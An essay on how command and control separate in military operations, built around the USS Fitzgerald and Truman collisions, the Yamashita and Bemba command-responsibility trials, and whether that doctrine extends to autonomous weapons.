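# Command Without Control in Distributed Military Decision-Making, and the Case for Clearly Defined Roles

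## What command and control mean and how they come apart

Command is a designated person's lawful authority to direct a military force, and responsibility for what it does. Control is the means and acts by which people steer, watch, correct and stop the force while it carries out orders. A sergeant who leads a handful of soldiers within earshot has both. In larger forces, subordinates, allied headquarters and automated systems do much of the steering, so a commander may have command without control, meaning responsibility for an action that he or she could not direct, observe or stop as it happened. This arises most easily in distributed decision-making, where several people, units or machines make choices that together produce one outcome, and none of them has all the information. One proposed remedy is the role description, a written statement of what each person or system decides, on what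 information, within what limits, and to whom it reports.

On a warship, different people hold command and control each night while the captain sleeps. On 16 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald left its home port of Yokosuka, Japan, for routine operations. According to the U.S. Navy's October 2017 *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain and his second-in-command, the executive officer, left the bridge at about 2300. The officer of the deck, the person responsible for the ship's safe navigation, then directed its movements. By 0100, three merchant ships were approaching from the right, and the rules of navigation required Fitzgerald to keep clear of them. It held its course at 20 knots until about a minute before the collision. The officer of the deck had mistaken the container ship ACX Crystal for another vessel that would pass farther off, and did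 not call the captain, although Navy procedures required it. At about 0130, Crystal's bow tore open the captain's cabin above the waterline and a sleeping compartment below it, and seven sailors died.

The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, had left explicit orders for the watch to notify him, but several reports those orders required that night never came, according to the Hudson Institute commentary *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries*. *Stars and Stripes* described him as asleep and "leaving control to the officer of the deck". He was still in command, and therefore accountable for the result. Two months later, Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin relieved him, the executive officer and the ship's senior enlisted sailor of their duties, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet's *Seventh Fleet announces USS Fitzgerald accountability determinations* (2017).

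### The official definitions

American joint doctrine, which binds all the US services, treats command as an authority and control as an activity. According to Colonel Frederick Coleman's *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, the doctrine in 2022 defined command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates, and to control as "to manage and direct forces and functions" consistently with that authority. In Coleman's shorter version, command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. Whoever has command may also control, but the people or systems that carry out control often act on the commander's behalf without having command authority themselves. He gives the example of a battle manager, who needs no command authority to decide where to send the next fighters when several sectors need help.

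NATO defines the terms differently, in definitions reprinted in the Canadian Army's *Command* (2018). Command is an authority that one individual holds for "the direction, coordination and control of military forces". Control is a smaller authority that a commander has over "part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or over organisations normally under someone else's command. It includes responsibility for implementing orders.

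Australia's newer text, the Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), replaced a volume called *Command and Control*, according to The Forge's *Doctrine audiobooks*, an Australian defence department page. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian text's main definitions. Its definition of control is NATO's, nearly word for word. Its definition of command has five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

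Who controlled Fitzgerald depends on which definition is used. Under the American wording, the officer of the deck was controlling the ship with borrowed authority. Under the NATO and Australian wording, control is an authority of commanders. Nobody had taken Benson's away, so, read literally, the definition leaves him in control of the ship while he slept. *Clarifying Command*, by two Marine officers (Friedman and Garard, 2020), cites US Marine Corps doctrine for the view that control consists of feedback about the effects of an action, and proposes renaming the subject "command and feedback". On that view, Benson had lost control well before the collision, because no reports were reaching him.

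In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann complained that the official definitions were circular. The definition of command used the word "control", the definition of control used concepts from the definition of command, and the definition of "command and control" restated control at greater length. They were referring to NATO's 1988 glossary, but the wording that the Canadian Army reprinted in 2018 is also circular. It says that command includes control, and that control is an authority of commanders for implementing orders, which is command again. Someone who already knows the difference will find these definitions acceptable, but they don't help an investigator work out whether command or control failed in a particular incident.

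The Canadian Army also writes that "command without control is ineffective", plainly using "control" in another sense, to mean the structures and procedures through which a commander gets anything done. This is the sense in which a commander can lose control. The warning would mean little if control were only a share of a commander's authority.

### Degrees of authority

Part of the confusion arises because forces often lend units to one another, and the lender rarely wants to give up all authority over them. NATO armies therefore distinguish five degrees of authority over a unit, which the Canadian Army lists in an annex from most to least.

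| Degree | What the receiving commander may do | What the commander may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Everything below, and administer and supply the unit | (no limit in this scheme) |
| Operational command | Split the unit up, give its parts separate missions, use it for any purpose | Take over its administration and supply |
| Operational control | Give the unit missions, within limits of function, time or place | Break it up for separate employment |
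| Tactical command | Give it tasks that serve the purpose of the loan | Give it a new mission |
| Tactical control | Coordinate its movement, local defence and use of ground | Give it tasks |

A commander who receives a unit on loan can pass on the same degree of authority over it or a lower one, under the same limits. The exception is full command, which no commander passes on.

In the Canadian Army's example, a higher headquarters assigns an engineer sub-unit to an infantry unit for a fixed period to help build field fortifications, normally under tactical command. The infantry commander can tell the engineers which positions to dig first, but he cannot send them to repair a bridge, because the higher commander lent them for fortifications and wants them back intact for a later job. Whoever has full command remains responsible for their administration and supply, and the infantry commander's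 authority over them ends when the digging ends. Under operational command, he could divide the engineers into parties and send each on its own mission.

While the engineers are on loan, they have two superiors, and everyone involved needs to know which degree of authority applies. Written roles help here because a one-word label settles in advance which orders each superior may give. A country that contributes troops to a multinational force may likewise grant operational control but nothing higher, to restrict what the coalition does with them.

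Formal labels such as "operational control" do not establish whether anyone can see the unit or stop it in time. A headquarters may formally have operational control of a company that has lost radio contact.

### Mission command

Some separation of command from control is deliberate. In mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Friedman and Garard base it on mission-type orders and the commander's intent. A mission-type order sets the task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, general method and end state, and it guides subordinates when their orders no longer cover the situation. According to the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, mission command is impossible without the commander's intent. The practice descends from the Prussian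 army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, although the Western forces that say they follow it apply it in quite different ways.

Friedman and Garard illustrate command without control with the American naval captain John Paul Jones. In 1778 the rebel commissioners authorised him to act "in the manner you shall judge best" against the enemies of the United States. Jones himself decided to raid the English harbour of Whitehaven in small boats. His crew had brought candles to set fire to the ships, but the candles went out. The men went looking for another flame, found some tar to feed the fire, and burned the ships. The commissioners knew too little about the situation to plan the raid or to correct it while it was under way.

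If control is judged only by who did the steering, the commissioners had even less of it than Benson. Their arrangement could still work because it did not depend on any message reaching them during the raid. Benson's did, because he had reserved decisions about close encounters with other ships for himself and could make them only if somebody woke him.

Friedman and Garard acknowledge that when commanders give up control, subordinates may fall short of expectations and the commander can no longer shape events directly. Keeping control has drawbacks too. Pigeau and McCann illustrate them with a scene from the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, in which a company commander fights on the ground while his battalion commander circles overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander circles a thousand feet or so above that, and the division commander watches from higher still. Radios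 and helicopters had made it easy to control too much. Pigeau and McCann do not conclude that micro-management is always wrong, and they leave the right balance to circumstances. Whether a machine could be the trusted subordinate is a separate dispute.

### Delegation, responsibility and accountability

A commander who delegates authority still answers for how subordinates use it. In the US Navy, the Code of Federal Regulations makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute", except where competent authority lifts it or the regulations provide otherwise. The officer may delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", but remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command.

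The regulation uses "responsibility" to mean two things. Responsibility in the narrower sense is the duty, before and during an action, to see that people do it properly. Accountability is the obligation afterwards to explain the outcome and bear the consequences. When an officer of the deck takes on responsibility for safe navigation at the start of a watch, the captain remains responsible too. If the ship hits something during the watch, both may have to account for it.

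The extent of this "absolute" responsibility is less certain than the regulation's wording suggests. The Japan Times' *U.S. Navy drops criminal charges* (2019) reported that the Navy charged Benson and Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the tactical action officer, with dereliction of duty through negligence resulting in death and with improperly hazarding a vessel. In April 2019 the Navy dropped the charges, and Navy Secretary Richard Spencer issued letters of censure instead. Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision, months of legal fury end* (2019) quoted Spencer telling Benson that he had been "singularly responsible for assessing and balancing risk", and then listing Benson's own decisions. Benson had gone to his cabin and left an inexperienced watch team, which he had approved, to take the ship through busy waters at night. He had not ordered the executive officer or the navigator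 to supervise the team, or revised his standing orders to allow for degraded equipment.

Every item on that list is a personal fault. Under a rule of strict liability, a captain could be guilty without any of them, because liability attaches to the position regardless of what its holder did. Benson's lawyer, Justin Henderson, said that Navy leaders had publicly insisted on such a rule but never tested it in court because it was "untenable, legally and factually". He was speaking for his client, but no court ruled on the point. A military judge had already found that statements by the Navy's two most senior admirals created the appearance of unlawful command influence, meaning pressure from superiors on the outcome of a court-martial. When the Navy dropped the case, it cited unspecified legal obstacles, and an official denied that the motions about command influence had affected the decision.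 One of the two admirals, John Richardson, recommended the letters of censure, according to the U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019). Benson disputed his letter in a written rebuttal, and by the end of the year he was leaving the Navy at the rank of commander, USNI News reported.

Administrative decisions can therefore end a captain's command and career, while a criminal conviction on charges like these would have required proof of negligence. International criminal law has its own test for commanders, effective control, which is the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

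Much of this happened again in a collision in February 2025. Dave Snowden, captain of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, left the bridge near Port Said at 10:55 p.m., planning to sleep until three. According to Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds*, he told the officer of the deck to notify him if any vessel came within 1,000 yards. The carrier was making 19 knots when the plan called for 10 and later for 5, and the officer passed other ships without consulting him. When Snowden returned to the bridge, the merchant ship Besiktas-M was 500 yards away. The officer of the deck ordered hard left rudder. Fifteen seconds later Snowden reversed the order to hard right, and the ships collided. He had regained control too late for it to help.

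Nobody was hurt. The Navy relieved Snowden within about a week, citing a "loss of confidence in his ability to command" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The investigators found that he had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to the navigator and the officer of the deck (quoted in Marine Corps Times, *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors*, 2025). Under the regulation, a captain remains responsible for whatever he delegates, so Snowden could not legally give up that responsibility, but in the investigators' view he behaved as if he had handed it over along with the task.

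### Pigeau and McCann's theory

Pigeau and McCann avoided the circular definition by not defining command as a kind of authority. They started with control, which they defined very broadly to include personnel, facilities and equipment, standard procedures, rules of engagement, military law, plans and even the chain of command. Some of these are structures, which narrow a problem to a manageable size, and others are processes, which are regulated procedures for using the structures. All of them reduce flexibility, because adopting any one procedure rules out others that might have suited the situation better.

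They argued that creativity and will are left to command, because somebody had to invent the procedures and somebody has to change them when they stop fitting. They therefore defined control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk" and command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". The definition of control depends on command but not the reverse, so the definitions are no longer circular.

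In Pigeau and McCann's account, will needs motivation and opportunity. They illustrate the loss of motivation with the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which employees perform only their written duties. It slows a business down because no set of rules covers all the small problems that people normally solve without being asked. The example is a reason to doubt that written role descriptions alone can repair a military organisation.

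The definitions apply to acts, whatever the rank of the person who performs them. A soldier who decides when to open fire is commanding, and a soldier who adjusts aim after each shot is controlling. If someone else tells the soldier when to shoot and when to stop, the two people divide command and control between them. A platoon commander who relays the company commander's order unchanged is only controlling. A pilot alone in a fighter can command despite having nobody to give orders to. By these definitions, the officer of the deck on Fitzgerald was the one in a position to command, because he or she had to judge a crowded and changing situation. Oddly, Benson, who was asleep, was not commanding, although he still occupied what Pigeau and McCann call the position of commander. The ordinary legal sense of command works better for deciding who is accountable, but Pigeau and McCann's is more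 useful for identifying whose judgement was needed that night.

The theory rests on what Pigeau and McCann called a fundamental assumption, that only humans command. They gave three grounds for it: only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected operational problems, only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, and only humans have the dedication to improve a merely satisfactory performance. Their definition of command includes the word "human", so it cannot serve as evidence for the assumption. The first ground is weaker than the second because it is an empirical statement from 2002 that more capable machines could undermine, while the point about responsibility does not depend on how capable a machine is.

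People differ in their capacity to command, and Pigeau and McCann measure the capacity along three dimensions.

Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. In their view armed forces train the first two heavily and neglect the others.

Authority is a person's power to act, the scope of that power, and the resources that go with it. The state grants legal authority, while peers and subordinates informally grant personal authority based on a person's reputation and example.

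Responsibility also has two parts. Extrinsic responsibility is a person's willingness to answer to superiors and followers for the authority he or she holds. Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation a person feels towards the mission, and Pigeau and McCann consider it the most fundamental component. They distinguish extrinsic responsibility from accountability. Superiors can list in writing what a subordinate must account for, but the subordinate does not have extrinsic responsibility until he or she accepts the list.

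Holding competency fixed, they describe four combinations of authority and responsibility. High authority with high responsibility is balanced command, which armed forces should aim for. Low authority with low responsibility is minimal command, which is also balanced and suits a recruit. High responsibility without enough authority is ineffectual command. Their example is the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, who led the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda and felt fully responsible for the mission but lacked the power to carry it out. High authority without an acceptance of responsibility is dangerous command, in which people abuse power. Competency also has to match authority and responsibility, because a beginner with too much authority is overwhelmed and an expert with too little gets bored.

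Benson, the ship's captain, was in balanced command while he was awake on the bridge. When he slept, he kept all his legal authority and responsibility. But authority in Pigeau and McCann's sense includes the power to act, and for two and a half hours he had almost no such power because nobody called on him to use it. In practice he had moved into ineffectual command. Others had denied Dallaire the means to act, whereas Benson had arranged his own absence and one call would have ended it. The officer of the deck fits none of the four combinations well. If Spencer was right that the watch team lacked experience, confidence and technical skill, the problem was competency, because the officer had more authority than the skill to use it. Snowden was in dangerous command if the investigators are right that he kept his authority but let go of his responsibility.

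### The prediction about machines

Pigeau and McCann wrote only one paragraph about automated systems, but its argument is still worth testing. They wrote that the need for speed and accuracy would make it attractive to let such systems take very fast defensive and offensive action, and that this could have two bad results. First, the machine would have authority but could not accept responsibility, which would put it in dangerous command. Second, its human commander would still have to accept responsibility for what the machine does but would have less authority than before, and so might end up in ineffectual command. They asked armed forces to consider these repercussions carefully but did not call for a ban.

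A machine in this position resembles the officer of the deck, except that an officer can accept responsibility on taking over the watch, feel that responsibility, and stand trial. The commander therefore has more to answer for when a machine errs than when an officer does.

American doctrine provides an objection to the argument. If systems that carry out control merely implement the commander's authority, as Coleman says, then the commander formally keeps all of that authority. Benson likewise had full formal authority over Fitzgerald at 0129. But Pigeau and McCann were concerned with the power to act, and a commander who may countermand a machine but has no time to do so has that power only on paper. Whether their prediction holds for a given system therefore depends on how much time the commander has and what he or she can see.

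Four questions show how command and control were separated in an incident: who held command, who or what held control, which role nobody had defined or filled, and who had to account for the outcome.

For Fitzgerald, the first two answers are Benson and the officer of the deck. The third involves three roles. Navy procedures and the captain's own orders required someone to call him, but nobody did. The combat information center, where a warship's crew assembles its tactical picture, should have been informing the bridge. According to an internal investigation that Navy Times obtained, the two teams distrusted each other so much that the lead officer on the bridge never communicated with the center during the shift. No senior officer was supervising the bridge in the captain's absence, because Benson had not assigned one. Better role descriptions might have supplied the supervisor, but they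 would have done little for the other two roles, which the crew already had. As for the fourth question, Benson, the executive officer, the senior enlisted sailor, Combs and several watchstanders all answered for the collision. The investigation had also found that the crew was exhausted, the ship was almost constantly at sea, and masking tape covered broken radar buttons. Combs's lawyer objected that the Navy was blaming a junior officer for a pace of operations that its own leaders had set.

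## The Yamashita and Bemba trials and the commander who lacks control

No court decided whether Commander Benson was guilty of a crime because of what his watch did while he slept. In two war-crimes trials, decided seventy years apart, judges faced a harder form of that question. They had to decide whether a commander is a criminal when his troops murder and rape and he says that he could not control them. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he neither ordered nor joined in if he failed to prevent or punish them.

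### Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. Over the following months, Japanese troops killed, tortured and raped civilians and prisoners across the islands. The worst atrocities took place in Manila in February 1945, where naval troops massacred residents while the Americans fought their way into the city. By then Yamashita was in the mountains of northern Luzon. He surrendered in September 1945, and within weeks the US Army put him before a military commission in Manila of five generals, none of them a lawyer.

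The prosecutors charged Yamashita with having "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, permitting them to commit atrocities. They listed 123 sets of incidents, but did not charge him with ordering any of them or allege in the charge that he knew of them. They argued that the crimes had gone on for so long and over so wide an area that he must have either deliberately permitted or secretly ordered them.

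Yamashita's lawyers answered that he had known nothing of the crimes and could not have stopped them. He had inherited a disorganised army short of food and fuel, and the American advance had cut it into pieces that could hardly communicate. In Manila he also faced a divided command. Japan's naval forces had always answered to a separate ministry, and they came under his tactical command only when the fighting moved ashore. He had ordered troops to withdraw from Manila, but the naval commander there stayed and fought. Yamashita said that he could direct the naval forces in land operations but that the navy kept the power to discipline them. In terms of NATO's five degrees of authority, he was claiming to have borrowed a unit that the navy still owned.

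On 7 December 1945 the commission sentenced Yamashita to hang. It acknowledged most of the difficulties his lawyers described, and called it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it held that a commander might be criminally liable where such crimes were widespread and he had made no effective attempt to discover and control them. It found that Yamashita had failed to provide the control that "the circumstances" required. It did not say what he should have done from the mountains, or what radio equipment he could have used to do it.

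The US Supreme Court decided *In re Yamashita* on 4 February 1946. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for a majority of six, held that the law of war requires a commander to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops. He based this duty on treaties that Japan had accepted, including the 1907 Hague rules, which require an armed force to have a commander responsible for his subordinates. Stone reasoned that without this duty, the protection of civilians and prisoners would largely fail, because nobody would have to restrain an invading army.

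The case reached the court as a petition for habeas corpus, a challenge to the lawfulness of Yamashita's detention, so the majority held that they could examine only the commission's authority to try him and not the evidence. Stone therefore did not decide whether Yamashita could have done more. The rule the majority approved limited a commander's duty to what was "within his power". Yamashita's lawyers needed that limit, but no civilian judge ever applied it to him.

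Justice Frank Murphy dissented because the charge did not allege that Yamashita had personally done wrong or known of the atrocities. He wrote that the Americans had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and were now condemning him for losing that control. He accepted that a commander who knew of atrocities and let them continue would be a different case. He also argued that a commander's duty to control his troops varies with the intensity of the battle, and that judging a defeated general's efficiency by the standards of a stable front invited the victor to punish him for losing. Murphy added that others might one day use the same reasoning to condemn American commanders and presidents.

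Justice Wiley Rutledge, whose dissent Murphy joined, objected mainly to how the trial was conducted. The commission had admitted hearsay and sworn statements from people the defence could not question, and had given the defence lawyers almost no time to answer dozens of late allegations. He also objected that the commission never clearly found that Yamashita knew of the crimes, so it was unclear whether it had convicted him for tolerating them or merely for being ignorant of them. The Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

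*In re Yamashita* has been a byword for strict liability ever since. The commission's thin reasons support that reading, but Stone's wording does not. American judges at Nuremberg moved away from strict liability almost at once, holding in the 1948 trial of the German high command that a place in the chain of command was not enough for guilt and that "there must be a personal dereliction". In Manila, the only role nobody had settled was discipline over sailors fighting on land under an army general. If Yamashita's account is true, a written order giving him that power might have made little difference in a besieged city, since the naval commander was already disobeying orders that Yamashita did have authority to give.

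### Effective control

The test that later courts use came from a case about the Čelebići prison camp in central Bosnia, where Bosnian government forces held Serb detainees in 1992 and guards killed, tortured and raped them. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council created in 1993, tried four men for these crimes. It issued its trial judgment in 1998 and its appeal judgment in 2001.

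Two of the four show how the test works. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp without a clear written appointment, and the judges convicted him as a superior because in practice the guards answered to him. Zejnil Delalić had impressive titles, as coordinator of supplies for the Bosnian forces in the area and later as commander of a formation called Tactical Group 1. The trial judges acquitted him because, according to the war-crimes news service IWPR, he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that his influence should be enough.

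The appeal judges rejected this and required effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish. They found that "substantial influence" short of that ability had too little support in state practice and judicial decisions, according to the judgment excerpt in IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the case-law database of the tribunal's successor body. They left open exactly how a superior must exercise that control. In the later trial of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges added that the power may be formal or merely factual, that the superior may be a civilian, and that effective control is more a question of fact than of law, according to the passage reprinted in Case Matrix Network's *M.3. The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates*.

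Effective control is narrower than control in the ordinary sense because directing troops in battle does not prove it. An officer may tell a borrowed unit where to go and still be unable to stop or punish its crimes, which is what Yamashita claimed about the sailors. Effective control is also wider, because it includes the ability to punish crimes afterwards. A commander who is asleep, out of radio range or a thousand kilometres away cannot stop crimes as they happen, but he may well have effective control if he can have the offenders arrested next week. Losing touch with the troops is therefore not a complete defence if the commander still has the means to deal with them later.

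Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, a superior is not criminally liable for failing to punish crimes that a subordinate committed before the superior took command. The tribunal's appeal judges restated the rule in 2013 in the case of the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić, as a Case Matrix Network extract shows. This leaves a gap when command changes, because the old commander no longer has the power to punish those crimes.

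The other question at Čelebići was what a commander had to know. The tribunal's statute covered a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. Prosecutors wanted this to include a commander who had neglected to find out. The appeal judges held that he must have had some information available to him that put him on notice, even if it was general. They gave the example of a commander who has received a report that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the report, as long as he had it.

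### Article 28

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out the doctrine. Paragraph (a) applies to military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders. Troops must first have committed a crime that the court can try, such as murder or rape as a war crime, and the prosecutor must then prove several things about the commander.

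First, the troops must have been under the commander's "effective command and control, or effective authority and control". The second phrase covers people without a state's commission, such as Mucić or the leader of a rebel army. The crimes must also have occurred "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Lawyers disagree about how strong this causal link must be. A failure to punish cannot cause a crime that is already over, though it may encourage the next one. During the Bemba appeal, the judges asked the parties whether the link had to be proved at all and, if so, how strong it had to be, but the majority decided the case without answering.

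The commander must have known, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. On its face, this is easier to prove than the Čelebići standard, because it can cover a commander who had no warning but would have had one if he had kept a proper reporting system. The same judges also left open whether the two standards really differ. Paragraph (b) sets a higher bar for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

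Under the last element, the commander is liable only if he did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power" to stop or punish the crimes, or to refer the case to whoever could investigate and try it. Bemba's case was decided on this element, which keeps Stone's phrase from 1946 almost unchanged.

### Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo was president of the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a political party based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and commander-in-chief of its army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003. On 21 March 2016 three ICC trial judges unanimously convicted him of murder and rape as crimes against humanity and of murder, rape and pillaging as war crimes, according to the court's announcement (reprinted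 in Lawdragon, 2016). It was the court's first conviction for command responsibility, and the judges sentenced him to eighteen years in prison.

The trial judges found that Bemba had a great deal of control even though he was in another country. He had the final say on decisions, controlled the force's money, could open inquiries and set up courts-martial, and eventually ordered the withdrawal. He responded to the allegations by giving a speech to the troops, meeting Patassé and the UN's representative, setting up an inquiry and two further missions, holding a court-martial and writing letters. The judges called these steps grossly inadequate and thought they were mainly meant to rescue the MLC's reputation. They also listed other steps he could have taken, such as moving his troops away from civilians.

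On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. They discontinued the case on the criminal acts that fell outside the charges and acquitted him of the rest. The majority's reasons, in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), concern the measures he took, and the majority did not find that he lacked effective control. They held that a commander's duty depends on his material ability to act, that nobody can blame him for failing to do "something he or she had no power to do", and that Article 28 does not impose strict liability. A commander may weigh costs and benefits and choose the measure that least disrupts his operations, as long as he can reasonably expect it to work. Judges who convict him must say concretely what he should have done at the time, and it is not enough to list the crimes alongside measures he might have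 tried.

Applying this, the majority found seven serious errors. The most important for distributed command was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". Witness P36 had testified that an MLC inquiry included Central Africans because they knew the language and the addresses and could talk to local people more easily. The majority inferred that Bemba depended on the local authorities and that his power to investigate was limited, though they accepted that the limits "did not completely curtail" it. They added that, as a remote commander, he was not part of the investigations and not answerable for their results.

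The ICC majority in *Bemba* held that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must let it work freely, so a court cannot fault him merely because the inquiry did badly. The court must establish that the shortcomings were serious, that he knew of them, that somebody could in practice have corrected them, and that correcting them was within his authority. This rule is much more forgiving than the one on an American warship, where the captain answers for the execution of whatever he delegates, as one would expect when the penalty is prison rather than the loss of a command.

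The trial judges made other errors that had little to do with distance. They ignored Bemba's uncontested claim that he had written to the Central African prime minister to request an international inquiry. They let his motives affect how they judged his actions, although a commander can protect his army's image and stop crimes at the same time. They never estimated how many crimes there were, so they could not tell whether his response was proportionate. Measures too weak for 500 crimes might have been adequate for 20. They also faulted him for not redeploying his troops, although the charges had not given him notice that he would have to explain this.

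Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański would have upheld Bemba's conviction. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, they wrote that the claim that Bemba could hardly investigate abroad was speculative and that the evidence contradicted it. He "could and did create commissions and missions", and two of them worked in the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. A mixed inquiry team showed that the practical difficulties could be overcome. The trial judges had in any case warned that evidence from witness P36 should be treated with particular caution.

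The dissenters also objected to the majority's method. In earlier appeals, the judges had asked whether any reasonable trial court could have reached the challenged finding. The majority asked instead whether the findings could reasonably be called into doubt. The trial had lasted almost four years, with 77 witnesses and 733 items of evidence, and the dissenters said the majority based its doubts on a small fraction of that record. Monageng and Hofmański pointed out that the majority used the letter to the prime minister to overturn the conviction without deciding whether it had been sent, and never worked out for itself what measures would have been enough.

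The dissenters are more persuasive on distance. Needing a local guide is an inconvenience, and the majority did not identify any step that Bemba tried to take and could not. The complaint about redeployment is stronger, because it would stand even if Bemba had commanded from nearby. Overall, the acquittal is weak authority for the idea that distance excuses a commander. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that drawing general distinctions by location would let remote commanders shirk their duties, and it notes that the trial judges did consider Bemba's distance. The majority did not adopt such a general rule, but lawyers defending other remote commanders will quote its judgment.

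In *Bemba*, one man held command, but his colonel in the field and the Central African authorities whom the troops were helping had much of the control. It was unclear who was responsible for investigating crimes. The trial judges thought that the local authorities had some disciplinary power over the MLC's soldiers but not the main share, and the appeal majority thought that even Bemba's "ultimate" authority might have had limits in practice. A written agreement between the MLC and Patassé's government, made before the troops crossed the river, could have specified who would arrest and try a soldier accused of rape. It would have helped the victims, and it would have helped the prosecutor because Bemba could not have pointed to someone else's jurisdiction. In the end, the ICC convicted no one for what those troops did.

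### Whether the doctrine reaches machines

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and it destroys a farmer's tractor and kills the farmer. Nobody chose the tractor as a target. The commander commanded the operation but could not call the weapon back. Moral philosophers call the apparent lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap. Criminal law can approach the case in three ways, which differ most in what they require the commander to have known.

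#### A machine is not a subordinate who commits crimes

As written, Article 28 does not cover the weapon. It holds commanders responsible for crimes committed by their forces. The court can try only natural persons under Article 25, and a crime normally requires intent and knowledge under Article 30. Software that classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle has neither in the statute's sense, so there is no underlying crime that the commander could have prevented. The commander's duty to submit the matter for prosecution also assumes that there is someone to prosecute.

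The people who work with the machine are still the commander's subordinates. If an operator deliberately loads a village's coordinates as a target, the operator commits a war crime, and Article 28 applies to the commander in the usual way. The court asks whether he knew, or should have known, that the operator was committing the crime or about to commit it. How the weapon works hardly matters, except as evidence of the operator's intent.

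The gap also arises with human soldiers. A gunner who honestly mistakes the tractor for a troop carrier has not intentionally attacked a civilian either, and his commander would escape liability under Article 28 for the same reason. But some human errors turn out on investigation to be crimes, while a machine's never do. As machines choose more of the targets, command responsibility will therefore apply to fewer of the wrongful deaths.

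#### Extending the doctrine by analogy

The case for extending the doctrine to machines rests on its purpose. The law makes commanders liable because they can stop dangerous subordinates from doing harm, and a commander may be able to stop a machine too. He can restrict where it operates, demand tests, ground it after a fault or refuse to use it. The judges in the Čelebići case had already based liability on material ability rather than formal rank. On this argument, it should not matter whether the thing a commander fails to restrain is capable of guilt.

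The knowledge requirement would carry over fairly well. The commander would be liable if he knew, or should have known, that the system was striking civilians or was about to. A test report showing that it confuses tractors with armoured vehicles would serve as the same kind of warning as the news that soldiers had been drinking. Under the Čelebići standard the report would have to be available to him, but under Article 28 he might be liable for never having asked for one. Stating in a role description who receives fault reports would therefore affect guilt as well as safety, because it would help to show what a commander should have known.

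The power to punish is hard to apply to a weapon. Nobody can court-martial it, and the nearest equivalent is to withdraw it and report the fault. This matters because a distant commander who cannot intervene in time still falls within the doctrine through his power to punish afterwards. With a machine he can only take preventive measures, and if he cannot recall it, he must take them before launch. His lawyer would quote the *Bemba* majority on what he had no power to do. A prosecutor would have to answer that he did have the power the day before, when he could have drawn a smaller search area, and specify which measure he should have taken.

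Article 22 of the Rome Statute is a more immediate obstacle. It forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A court that takes this prohibition seriously is unlikely to count a machine among the "forces" or its malfunction as a crime, even though Article 28 arguably defines a form of liability rather than a crime. States could amend the treaty or pass domestic laws, but judges probably cannot make the change themselves.

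#### Liability for the decision to use the weapon

A prosecutor can charge the commander with his own act instead of relying on Article 28. A commander who sends the weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as if he had fired a rifle at them. His loss of control after launch is no defence, because the crime lies in the decision to launch, which he did control. The same applies to the separate war crime of launching an attack that he knows will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

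This approach doesn't require pretending that machines are subordinates, but it requires the most knowledge on the part of the accused. Under Article 30, a person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 read those words as requiring near certainty, so foreseeing a risk and accepting it would not be enough.

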